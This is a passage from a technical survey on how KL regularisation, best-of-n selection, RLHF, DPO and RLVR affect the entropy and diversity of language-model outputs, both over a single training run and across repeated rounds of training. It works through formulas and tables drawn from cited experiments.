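The covariance is taken over the reference policy's answers. As the policy moves away from the reference, entropy falls if the reward model scores already common answers higher, and at first rises if it scores rare ones higher. Since s is proportional to the square root of KL, one run can gain as much entropy as another loses at the same small distance. When reward is unrelated to how common an answer was, the covariance term is zero and a smaller effect remains: entropy falls by about as much as KL rises.

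*LIRE* (2024) varies the sampling temperature to obtain points at different KL distances from the same trained models. Lower temperatures make answers more alike and higher ones make them more varied, but either change can move a policy away from its reference. Sharpening an 80/20 split between two answers to 95/5 gives a KL distance of just over 0.09 nats from the original split, and so does flattening it to 61/39.

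### Best-of-n and RLHF in Kirk's data

In Kirk and colleagues' LLaMA experiments, best-of-16 sampling avoided the small loss of across-input diversity that RLHF caused, and GPT-4 also rated its summaries above the RLHF ones. Selection adds at most 1.84 nats of KL distance. The axis on the plot of KL distance during the PPO run goes up to 15, so PPO probably moved several times as far and still produced a worse result, as expected from Gao and colleagues' findings.

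The two distances are not strictly comparable. Kirk and colleagues sampled the best-of-16 candidates at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts the distribution before any selection, and the formula doesn't include that shift.

The experiments with the OPT models used best-of-64, and the results are less favourable to it. The table gives the embedding distance between summaries of different posts.

| OPT model size | Supervised | Best-of-64 | RLHF |
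|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Best-of-64 slightly lowered across-input diversity at every model size, and in the largest model its summaries were less varied than those from RLHF. Selection by the reward model can therefore reduce across-input diversity by itself, although a lower sampling temperature could also have contributed.

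RLHF reduces per-input diversity the most, but the evidence for comparing it with best-of-n on this measure is limited. Kirk and colleagues show best-of-16 only as points on a plot against win rate, without printed values. However, best-of-n limits how much more probable any answer can become to a fixed factor, which a KL distance of the same size does not. An answer cannot win unless it is among the n samples, so best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as probable as it was under the reference. If the reference writes a summary once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, whereas a trained policy at the same distance of 1.84 nats could write it about one time in six.

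This safeguard covers exact texts, not their meanings. If half of the reference's summaries blame the poster's boyfriend for a quarrel and the reward model always scores those higher, best-of-16 will choose one of them in all but one of 65,536 cases. Nearly eliminating the other reading would take only 0.69 nats of KL.

### Nats per answer and nats per token

The figures above are all for whole answers, but many training programs compute KL at each token, and some studies report an average per token. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), for instance, defines the penalty at each token, while LIRE reports the average per sequence. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025), the KL distance for a whole answer is the expected sum of the next-token distances along answers that the trained policy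 generates.

Dividing by length converts nats per answer to nats per token only if length stays the same, and RLHF often makes answers longer. Suppose a policy's distance is 0.05 nats per token throughout a run while its answers grow from 100 to 200 tokens. The distance per answer doubles from 5 to 10 nats, so the policy appears to move away from the reference only when distance is reported per answer.

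KL per answer and KL per token can move in opposite directions. Suppose a policy is 10 nats from its reference on answers of 100 tokens, or 0.1 nats per token, and then learns to add a closing paragraph of 100 tokens. If starting the paragraph adds 2 nats and the reference would have continued it in nearly the same way, the distance rises to 12 nats per answer but falls to 0.06 per token. The answers have probably become more alike, since they now share an ending, but the dose measured per token is smaller.

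The strength of a given β also depends on whether KL is averaged per token or summed over the whole answer. For 100-token answers, a β of 0.05 on the per-token average is as weak as a β of 0.0005 on the whole-answer KL. The best-of-n formula gives KL per answer, so a distance of 1.84 nats on that scale is far smaller than 1.84 nats per token, which would total 184 nats over a 100-token answer.

### The shortage of diversity curves

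Researchers usually plot reward against KL distance. Bai et al., Gao et al., Brown et al., LIRE and the ABC paper all do this, and none of them plots diversity against KL distance. Plots of diversity against KL distance are much rarer, so the shape of that relationship in real preference training is largely unmeasured.

Studies that measure diversity tend to compare it with something other than KL distance from the reference. Kirk and colleagues plot it against win rate. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) trains policies by minimizing different divergences from a target distribution that encodes the preferences, and plots diversity against alignment with that target. Reverse KL gave high alignment and little diversity, forward KL gave the opposite, and Jensen-Shannon divergence fell between them. These divergences measure the policy's distance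 from the target, so they cannot replace a measure of its distance from the reference.

*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) treats KL distance from the base model as a sign of diversity. It trains several copies of a model on reasoning that the copies generate themselves, which is not preference optimization. On 500 mathematics problems, the copies' distance from the base model grew with each round of training. This shows that the copies changed, but not that they became more varied, since a model that had collapsed onto one way of solving problems would also be far from the base model.

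Researchers could draw part of the missing curve from data they already log. The average of −ln π over a policy's own answers estimates its entropy, and the average of −ln π_ref over the same answers estimates the cross-entropy. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) recommends looking at both quantities when evaluating diffusion language models. Doing the same for a preference-trained policy would show whether its distance from the reference came from lost entropy or from a change of content.

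Entropy would still only partly substitute for diversity. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the effective number of choices for the next token, and finds that it correlates only weakly with the lexical diversity of sampled answers. A full curve therefore requires sampling several answers per prompt from many checkpoints of the same run and scoring their diversity in wording and meaning.

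## How diversity changes over the steps of one training run

A model can lose diversity steadily, mostly in the first steps, or in one sudden collapse, and comparing it only before and after training cannot distinguish these patterns. The pattern affects when to stop a run, because stopping halfway preserves little diversity if most of it is lost early. But few studies sample answers at many checkpoints and score their diversity. Most step-by-step evidence concerns token entropy in RLVR, where a checker marks answers right or wrong, and it may not carry over to preference optimization.

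### An idealized run

Suppose that each training step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(η · r(y)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t steps the policy is

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( ηt · r(y) ) / Z_t

Without a KL penalty, such a run passes through the optimal policy for each value of β when ηt = 1/β.

If a prompt has 16 answers that start out equally likely, and one earns 1 more point of reward than the others, that answer's probability after t steps is e^(ηt) / (e^(ηt) + 15). The last column of the table shows the average entropy over four such prompts, where the best answer leads by 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 points.

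| ηt | Best answer's share | Output entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers | Average entropy over four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2.77 | 16.0 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.45 | 11.6 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 78% | 1.10 | 3.0 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 96% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Every step raises the best answer's log-odds by the same amount, η, yet entropy falls by 0.3 nats in the first interval, 1.3 in the second and 0.2 in the last. Someone who saw only this prompt might conclude that the model collapsed between 2 and 4 and look for a cause, although the training had not changed. An apparent phase in a diversity curve is therefore weak evidence of a separate mechanism.

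The average over four prompts falls much more evenly, because each prompt loses its variety at a different time. Real prompts also differ in how sharply the reward model separates their answers. The average can therefore fall smoothly even when individual prompts lose variety abruptly, and a developer who logs only the average will not see which prompts have already narrowed to one answer.

Ordinary gradient ascent makes the single-prompt curve even more S-shaped. In Sinha and colleagues' growth equation, the log-odds of the best answer over any other grow at a rate of (16/15) · p(1 − p), where p is the best answer's share. This rate rises from 0.06 at the start to 0.27 when p reaches one half, then falls, so the share grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

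A KL penalty changes the level at which diversity stops declining. If s is the strength of the tilt towards high rewards, the penalty offsets more of the reward as s increases, so s grows at the rate η(1 − βs) and levels off at 1/β. With β = 0.25, the best answer's share rises towards a limit of 78%. At ηt = 4, the share is 78% without a penalty and 46% with it. In this idealized case, β determines the final level of diversity, and training length determines how close the policy gets to it.

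### The covariance rule

The rate at which entropy changes has a simple formula. In the idealized run, an answer's probability changes at the rate η · π(y) · (r(y) − E[r]), so answers above the policy's current average reward grow and the rest shrink. Differentiating the entropy, H = −Σ π ln π, then gives

dH/dt = −η · Cov( r, ln π )

The covariance is over the policy's current answers, so the rule extends the earlier formula for a small tilt to the whole run. Substituting the formula for π_t splits the covariance in two:

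dH/dt = −η · [ Cov( r, ln π_ref ) + ηt · Var(r) ]

The first term is the small-tilt effect, which raises entropy if the reward favours answers that the reference rarely gives. The variance term can only lower entropy, and the factor ηt gives it more weight as training continues.

Entropy can therefore rise before it falls. Suppose the reference gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B's reward is 1 point higher. Entropy starts at 0.33 nats and peaks at 0.69 when ηt is 2.2, where the two answers are equally likely. It returns to 0.33 at 4.4 and drops to about 0.1 at 6. A developer who measured entropy only at 0 and 4.4 would find no change, although the most likely answer had switched from A to B.

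Language models choose tokens, not whole answers, so researchers usually apply the rule to each next-token choice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, use this approximation for one update at one position:

ΔH ≈ −η · E[ A · (1 − π)² · ( ln π + H ) ]

A is the sampled token's advantage, π its probability and H the entropy before the update. The last factor is positive for relatively common tokens, those with a probability above e^(−H). Rewarding a common token or penalizing a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalizing a common one raises it. The formula assumes that changing one token's score in one context does not affect any other score, which is not true of a neural network with shared parameters.

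Tests of the rule have given mixed results. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout RLVR training, which would explain why entropy kept falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak rank correlations between the covariance and step-to-step changes in entropy. The suggested reason is that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real runs use other optimizers.

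The disagreement is probably about the approximation and not about the rule. For any small change in a policy, whatever caused it,

dH/dt = −Cov( ln π, d ln π/dt )

This holds exactly, but the assumption that an answer's log-probability rises in proportion to its advantage can fail. The covariance can then still predict the general direction of a run while predicting individual steps badly.

### Early drops in RLVR

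Xu and colleagues tracked entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, and most of the decline came early. Average token entropy began at about 0.25 nats, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%. It dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and was soon close to zero. The curve was very similar when they made one update per batch of answers instead of eight, so reusing old samples does not explain the drop.

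Cui and colleagues also describe a sharp early drop as the usual pattern in RLVR runs that do nothing to prevent it. They relate entropy to performance on test problems, R, with the formula

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve. Lowering entropy from 1 nat to 0.5 adds 1.07a to performance, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds only 0.65a, and performance cannot exceed b − a. On this account, a run makes much of its progress while entropy is falling fast, then stalls because the model has too few alternatives left to try. The formula describes a relationship within runs of this kind and does not show that a model must lose entropy to improve.

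Other RLVR studies report a more even decline. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), token entropy trended steadily down under GRPO in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. *VIMPO* (2026) found a mostly monotonic fall in two versions of GRPO, while its own algorithm reached low entropy quickly and then showed small recoveries. Even in a monotonic fall, most of the loss can happen early, and because entropy cannot go below zero, every long decline has to flatten out. When it flattens depends partly on how much entropy the model starts with.

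*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of RLVR. Verma calls the decline steady, but the chart comparing five versions of the agent interpolates between logged endpoints, so the two values fit a straight line and an early drop equally well. In the fifth version, which limited updates on tokens where probability and advantage rose together, entropy swung up and down by shrinking amounts. Verma first thought it had settled at 0.73, but by step 750 it was still drifting down towards 0.64.

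*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures diversity in final answers instead of tokens. It treats training as a long series of attempts at the same questions and counts how many questions the model has solved and how many distinct final answers it has given so far. For comparison, a fixed copy of the starting model gets the same number of attempts. As training continued, the trained model's rate of solving new questions fell faster than the fixed copy's, and eventually the trained model had solved fewer questions in total than the copy.

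The trained model also gave fewer distinct answers, and the loss was even greater on questions it had never solved. The idealized run cannot produce this result. With right-or-wrong rewards, all answers to a question get the same reward if none are correct, so training on that question should not change the model's answers to it. The variety must have disappeared because of what the model learned on other questions, which makes the timing of the loss harder to predict from rewards.

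### Entropy surges in agent training

Entropy can rise again after it falls. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained language model agents on household tasks in a text-based world and on a simulated shopping site. The rewards came from task success, so this is RLVR. Entropy first fell as the agents learned to write commands in the correct format. It then repeatedly shot up and gradually subsided through the rest of the run.

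They trace the surges to similarities between successful and failed attempts. An agent's attempts at a task share most of their text, and the network represents them in much the same way, so an update that makes a failed attempt less probable can also make successful ones less probable. Because the successful attempts were already the most probable, the covariance between ln π and its rate of change becomes negative, and entropy rises. The policy then samples more varied attempts, which are easier to tell apart, so training can again concentrate on the successful ones, which sets up the next surge.

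The added variety was mostly useless. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at various checkpoints and found that repeated sentences and invented product details became much more common during surges. Rewards often stalled or fell at the same time.

Li and colleagues regard the cycle as specific to agents and contrast it with single-turn reasoning, where entropy usually falls and stays low. But DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers that often resemble the preferred ones. The rise and fall of token entropy that Shi and colleagues saw in troubled DPO runs might reflect the same interference on a smaller scale, although no one has tested this directly.

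### Token entropy, wording and ideas

Many of these curves show token entropy, so it matters whether token entropy tracks the kinds of variety that users notice. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of variety in the same runs. They trained a model to propose improvements to machine learning systems, and a verifier that had learned from the results of past code changes scored each proposal. The study falls between the two types of training. Its reward is a learned score, as in RLHF, but it predicts technical success instead of human preference.

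Over 50 steps of GRPO, average token entropy fell from 2.11 to 1.94. Another language model sorted each proposal into one of five categories, such as changes to the optimizer or to the attention mechanism, to measure the variety of ideas. The entropy of the distribution across categories fell by 24.3%, and the share of the most common category rose by 29.1%. Both changed steadily. No sudden collapse is visible, but the published curves average over five steps and would blur a very short one.

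The table shows the changes for GRPO and six other methods, most of which are designed to keep the model exploring. Token entropy comes from the training log, and the other two measures come from a separate set of test prompts.

| Method | Token entropy | Distinct two-word sequences | Entropy of idea categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOD | −19.1% | −2.0% | +6.4% |
| Entropy-based advantages | −15.3% | −2.9% | −9.4% |
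| STEER | −17.7% | −3.6% | −21.1% |
| DAPO | −18.0% | −4.7% | −22.4% |
| GRPO | −8.4% | −3.5% | −24.3% |
| Entropy bonus | −15.3% | −5.6% | −26.6% |
| CISPO | −21.9% | −7.5% | −28.6% |

GRPO kept the most token entropy but lost more variety of ideas than four of the other methods. SPOD, which Zou and colleagues designed to protect rare categories, lost more than twice as much token entropy as GRPO and ended with a more even mix of ideas than it started with. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between the two measures is almost zero.

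Zou and colleagues conclude that the loss occurs at the level of ideas and that variety of wording barely changes. The claim about wording needs care, because a percentage change in the number of distinct two-word sequences is not comparable with a percentage change in the entropy of five categories. A large change in content may alter only a small part of the vocabulary. Ranking the seven methods by their change in wording also gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their change in ideas, with a rank correlation of 0.89. With so few methods this could partly be luck, but it suggests that even a small drop in distinct n-grams deserves attention.

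The policy also concentrated more on one category as the verifier improved, so a noisy reward does not fully explain the loss of diversity. The most common category's share was 49.1% with the weakest verifier, 58.8% with a better one and 62.5% with the best. A more accurate verifier should separate good categories from mediocre ones more consistently, which would reward concentration more strongly.

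Token entropy also reflects variation in wording, so raising it does not necessarily help a model find new approaches. In the RLVR experiments in *DyJR* (2026), adding a token-entropy bonus to GRPO barely changed average accuracy on six benchmarks, which was 29.7% with the bonus and 29.8% without it.

Diversity can fall during RLHF even when entropy stays constant, as *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) shows for image generation models. These models turn noise into a picture through a series of small steps, each of which adds random noise of a preset size. The entropy of each step depends only on that size and the number of dimensions, so training cannot change it. During RLHF, the images still became more alike in the features that affect the reward model's scores.

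### The evidence from preference optimization

The evidence from preference optimization supports a gradual decline in diversity, but it comes from a handful of runs, few of which have published numbers. Asked how much entropy Gao and colleagues' policies lost under PPO, a member of the team replied that entropy typically falls roughly linearly over a run, sometimes slightly faster near the start, and fluctuates more than KL distance. The reply described general experience and included no data.

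KL distance in the same study grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. By the covariance rule, entropy would also fall slowly at first and then faster if reward were unrelated to how common an answer was. If entropy did fall linearly from the beginning, as described, that suggests the reward model already favoured answers that the starting policy often gave.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of answers declined continuously during an RLHF run. Some of the tasks in that run used a verifier or a known correct answer, so the run was not pure preference optimization. The study does not measure whether the answers also became less varied in meaning.

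The most direct evidence comes from text-to-image models. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with their own variant, APO, which restricts changes in directions where the reference model is most sensitive. They trained on about 851,000 image pairs. At intervals during training, they measured how different the images for a single prompt looked and how much they varied in content, using features from two vision networks.

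Under DPO, the images became more and more alike on both measures, and the gap between DPO and APO widened as training went on. APO's reward scores rose steeply within the first 1,000 steps, while DPO needed nearly twice as many steps to reach a comparable level, so the gap did not arise because APO had learned less. DPO's images also drifted further from a standard set of photographs, by a measure that reflects both quality and variety. All the diversity results appear as curves without printed values, so only the direction of change is clear, not its rate.

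None of these runs shows a sudden collapse, though an averaged curve could hide one on particular prompts. The runs also don't establish the sharp early drop that is common in RLVR. The only evidence that the loss is concentrated early in training is a remark that entropy sometimes falls slightly faster at first. Repeated surges are documented only in agent training.

Most of the available figures for text models trained with DPO compare only two points in training, which is too few to check these shapes. In one experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct listed five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model selected the best and worst lists as training pairs. After 1,000 steps of DPO on stored pairs, 16 lists for the same title contained an average of 31.1 different words, down from 47.8. The result does not show when during training this large drop happened.

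In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment with invented people, average diversity was 24.07% at the start, 20.44% after 50 steps of DPO on stored pairs and 8.54% after 400 steps of online DPO. These figures are not a time course, because the two trained models come from separate runs that differ in the source of their pairs as well as in length. They checked the models every 50 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward, so the step counts also reflect how quickly each run learned the answer format.

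The percentages would also fall during training even if the model's variety stayed the same. Each is the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted answers among 10,000 attempts. The starting model formatted fewer than half of its answers correctly and the trained models nearly all of theirs, so the trained models have larger samples, which contain a larger share of repeats. Multiplying each percentage by the number of correctly formatted answers gives the actual count of different values.

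| | Correctly formatted answers | Different first names | Different cities | Different occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4,551 | 1,386 | 629 | 1,271 |
| DPO on stored pairs, step 50 | 9,925 | 2,278 | 1,036 | 2,771 |
| Online DPO, step 400 | 9,999 | 1,161 | 319 | 1,082 |

DPO on stored pairs produced many more distinct names, cities and occupations than the starting model did. For occupations, the percentage of distinct answers was almost identical in a sample more than twice as large, which suggests that variety increased. The apparent loss after 50 steps is therefore unreliable. The loss under online DPO is real, because that model produced fewer distinct values than the starting model from more than twice as many answers.

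In this experiment, 350 steps of training with online DivPO raised average diversity to 54.14%, so a long run did not always reduce diversity. The covariance rule predicts an increase here because DivPO favours answers that the policy seldom gives.

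## Repeated rounds of preference training

Preference data goes out of date as a model trains on it, because the model soon produces answers unlike the ones annotators compared, which came from an earlier version. Developers therefore often stop, collect new comparisons and train again. The amount of diversity lost in each round depends partly on how they handle the reference policy between rounds.

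### The steps of one round

In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt. A reward model, an AI judge or an answer checker scores them, and the developer pairs good answers with bad ones. The model then trains on the pairs, usually for one epoch. In iterated RLHF, the developer trains a new reward model on the new comparisons, then runs PPO against it.

Before each new round, the developer decides whether to continue training from the latest weights or restart from the supervised model, and whether to keep the same reference model. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO typically uses the model from the previous round as the new reference. The penalty then starts again from zero and no longer keeps the policy close to the original model.

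### How the optimum compounds

Suppose the reward r stays the same in every round. The optimum of the first round is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the original reference. If training reaches it and the developer makes it the new reference, the second round multiplies by the same factor again. After n rounds,

π_n(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β )

This is the optimum of a single round with a coefficient of β/n. Three rounds at β = 0.3 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1. If the developer keeps the original reference, the optimum remains π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) in every round, and further rounds can only bring the policy closer to it.

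The table applies this to the earlier example in which 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and the original reference gives each answer half the time. Here β is 1, the value that reproduces the raters' split in a single round. The KL distances, in nats, are for the case where the reference changes.

| Round | A's share, original reference kept | A's share, reference replaced | KL from latest reference | KL from original reference |
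|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 80% | 94.1% | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 80% | 98.5% | 0.02 | 0.61 |

A developer who logs only the distance from the latest reference would see it shrink towards zero while the policy kept moving away from the original model. Entropy falls by 0.19 nats in the first round, 0.28 in the second and 0.14 in the third. The third drop is smaller only because little entropy remains.

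Rewards usually change between rounds. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives the general result, in which the rewards of all rounds add up:

π_n(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( [ r₁(y) + … + r_n(y) ]/β )

Early mistakes therefore persist. If the first reward model overrates an answer by 0.3 points and β is 0.3, the answer's log-odds stay 1 nat too high even if every later reward model is accurate. But opposed rewards can cancel. If a second group of raters prefers B by 80 to 20, a round trained on their judgments undoes a round trained on the first group's. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting rewards to keep variety when a model repeatedly retrains on selected samples of its own outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*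 (2024) proves that with a single reward, such retraining converges to the answers with the highest reward.

Compounding does not change the relative odds of answers with equal rewards, provided each round of training reaches its optimum. If the reward for a mathematics problem depends only on correctness, the correct answers keep the same odds relative to one another after any number of rounds, and so do the wrong ones. Any loss of variety within either group must therefore have another cause.

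### Iterative training on problems with known answers

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found such a loss in *Progress or Regress?*. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, common sense and programming. In each later round, they sampled 50 responses per problem from the model at a temperature of 0.75 and marked each as correct or incorrect by its final answer. Iterative supervised training then trained on the correct responses, iterative DPO (β = 0.3) trained on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, and a third method alternated the two.

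Three measures of diversity fell over the rounds under every version, among both correct and incorrect answers: distinct n-grams, embedding distance and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations in the answers, called logical diversity. The scores appear only as plotted curves, so the size of the drop in each round is uncertain. Iterative DPO kept slightly more embedding distance than iterative supervised training.

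That difference may not be due to the loss function. Each supervised round made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while each DPO round made one pass at a tenth of that rate. Each supervised round therefore trained the model much more than a DPO round did.

Rising accuracy also accounts for part of the n-gram decline among correct answers, because a more accurate model produces more correct answers per problem and larger sets contain more repeats. The sets of incorrect answers shrank as accuracy rose, which should have raised their n-gram scores, but those scores also fell. The average embedding distance does not have this set-size bias.

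Sampling temperature is a likely cause of the diversity loss in the supervised version. At a temperature of 0.75, a model's samples are less varied than its own probabilities, and a model that imitates them perfectly starts the next round with those sharper probabilities. Each round then multiplies the log-odds between two next tokens by 1/0.75. A 60/40 split becomes about 85/15 after five rounds, even if both tokens always lead to correct answers. Real training does not fit its samples perfectly, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

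Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off or slightly declined after four or five rounds. With DPO, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 71.0%, up from 61.8% after the initial fine-tuning. When they allowed the initial fine-tuned model up to 64 attempts at each problem, it solved nearly all the problems that later versions had newly solved. The rounds had mostly made the model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, and had added few new abilities.

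### The counterexample from computer-aided design

Repeated preference training doesn't always leave a model with less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add constraints to engineering sketches, such as a rule that two lines stay parallel. A program checks whether the constraints determine the sketch's shape without contradicting one another or distorting the sketch.

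Eight sets of constraints were generated for each sketch at temperature 1. The overlap column in the table shows the average share of constraints that two sets for the same sketch have in common. Expert iteration is repeated supervised training on the model's own successful outputs.

| | Unique outputs | Overlap | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.2% | 0.623 | 8.5% | 20.5% |
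| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.7% | 0.782 | 33.3% | 42.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 52.8% | 0.775 | 59.4% | 68.3% |
| Expert iteration | 62.8% | 0.720 | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GRPO | 34.0% | 0.881 | 81.5% | 83.4% |

Two rounds of DPO gave more unique outputs and much better results than the supervised model. But the overlap hardly changed, so many of the extra unique outputs may differ only slightly from others. Some are also failures, because the share of sketches that the program could not solve rose from 3.9% to 7.6%, and each new way of failing counts as a unique output.

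The experiment provides little evidence about how diversity changes from round to round. Casey and colleagues ran only two rounds of DPO and report diversity after the second, so it could have risen in one round and fallen in the other. They also used label smoothing of 0.3, which treats each preference as if it had a 30% chance of being wrong. In the usual form of that loss, the best margin for a pair is ln(0.7/0.3)/β, or 8.5 nats at their β of 0.1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin.

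The GRPO result also doesn't show what happens without repeated rounds, because GRPO samples fresh answers throughout training and these runs replaced the reference model every 100 steps. The comparison therefore mixes differences in algorithm, amount of training and how the reference model was handled.

Expert iteration is the more informative case because it resembles the supervised version in Wu's study but kept far more diversity. It sampled at temperature 1 instead of 0.75, which fits the explanation that sharpened samples cause much of the diversity loss. The two studies also differ in task and number of rounds, so comparing them cannot confirm that explanation.

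### DIVE and the choice of training pairs

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, trained Mistral-7B for six rounds on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. They used β = 0.4 and replaced the reference model after every round. If the reward stayed the same throughout, the optimum after six rounds would match that of a single round with β = 0.4/6 ≈ 0.067. The loss gave equal weight to DPO and to imitating the preferred answers.

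In the standard procedure, diversity fell from round to round, and it fell more when the model wrote 50 answers per problem than when it wrote 10. This is surprising, since a larger pool contains more answers to choose from. Diversity may have fallen more with 50 answers because the model trained on more pairs. Each problem supplied at most five pairs, and with 50 answers, more problems would have enough right and wrong ones to reach that limit.

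Diversity fell most on easy problems. Where the model was right at least 80% of the time, diversity fell by 43.8% among correct answers and 53.4% among incorrect ones. Where it was right less than 20% of the time, the drops were 19.7% and 25.0%, respectively.

DIVE has two remedies. The first enlarges the pool by sampling more answers and keeping those from all previous rounds. The second discards answers whose embeddings are extreme outliers, then builds a set by repeatedly adding whichever remaining answer most increases the set's diversity. The table gives diversity among correct answers for runs with 50 samples per problem, each measured at its most accurate round.

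| | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Pass@1 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, standard | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, earlier rounds added | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| GSM8K, diverse selection | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K, both | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, standard | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, earlier rounds added | 0.635 | 0.247 | 19.0% | 60.6% |
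| MATH, diverse selection | 0.694 | 0.264 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| MATH, both | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Selection accounts for most of the improvement. With both remedies, embedding distance on GSM8K was 43% higher than under the standard procedure, and accuracy was no lower. However, the added variety did not help the model solve more problems in 50 attempts, and on MATH it solved slightly fewer.

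A comparison by Qin and colleagues also bears on whether diversity losses accumulate across rounds. They trained two versions with equally large answer pools in each round, growing from 10 answers per problem to 60. One version kept its old answers and added ten new ones per problem each round, while the other drew the whole pool from the current model. The version that kept old answers stayed more diverse, although it needed only 60 samples per problem in total instead of 210. Sampling more from a model that had already lost diversity did not fully make up for discarding earlier models' answers.

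The diversity gap between the standard procedure and DIVE also widened over the rounds, while accuracy peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds. Reward or accuracy can therefore level off while diversity keeps falling.

### Many small rounds or a few large ones

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the total number of preference pairs constant and varied the number of training rounds. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on its own answers, ranked by a reward model, and updated the reference model every round. Training in many small rounds was more stable and led to higher scores than training in a few large ones, though making the rounds even smaller eventually brought only marginal gains. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

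They measured quality with chat benchmarks but did not measure diversity. Answers also grew much longer over the rounds because models can raise their scores by writing more, which Shen and colleagues call length exploitation. Any later test of diversity would have to correct for length.

Shen and colleagues suggest that small rounds help because both the training answers and the reference stay recent. They did not test the two separately. A new reference by itself lets the policy move much farther. In the earlier calculation for a single preference pair at β = 0.5, the margin reached 6.3 nats after 100 units of training but only 11.0 after 1,000. Replacing the reference resets the measured margin to zero, which restores the gradient to its starting size. Ten stretches of 100 units, each with a new reference, would add up to about 63 nats.

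At β = 0.1, the same ten stretches give 44 nats instead of 22. So with frequent replacements, the larger β moves the policy farther in this example, the opposite of its effect in one long run. Optimizers such as Adam would weaken this reversal, but the effect of a given β still depends on the number of rounds.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) updates the reference model during DPO for a similar reason, either by replacing it with the current policy at fixed intervals or by continually blending the policy's parameters into it.

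AIPO's own loss, designed to limit the growth in length, could also reduce variety. It multiplies the reference's log-odds between the two answers by 1 + α, where α is positive:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ] − β(1 + α) ln[ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

At the optimum, the odds between two equally rewarded answers are the reference model's odds raised to the power 1 + α, so the more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other. If each round's model becomes the next reference, the power after n rounds is (1 + α)ⁿ. Soft Preference Learning instead moves the odds closer to even when its entropy coefficient is larger than β. Without diversity measurements, it is unknown how much this matters in practice.

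### Reference resets in long runs

A fixed reference can preserve variety, but it sometimes severely limits performance. d'Aliberti and colleagues kept the initial policy as the reference throughout RLVR. On the snack-planning problems, training with β = 0.3 produced a final PCMD of 0.93, close to the initial 0.91, and a pass@8 of 82.5%. On another type of problem, the same coefficient limited pass@8 to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for the method that replays stored solutions.

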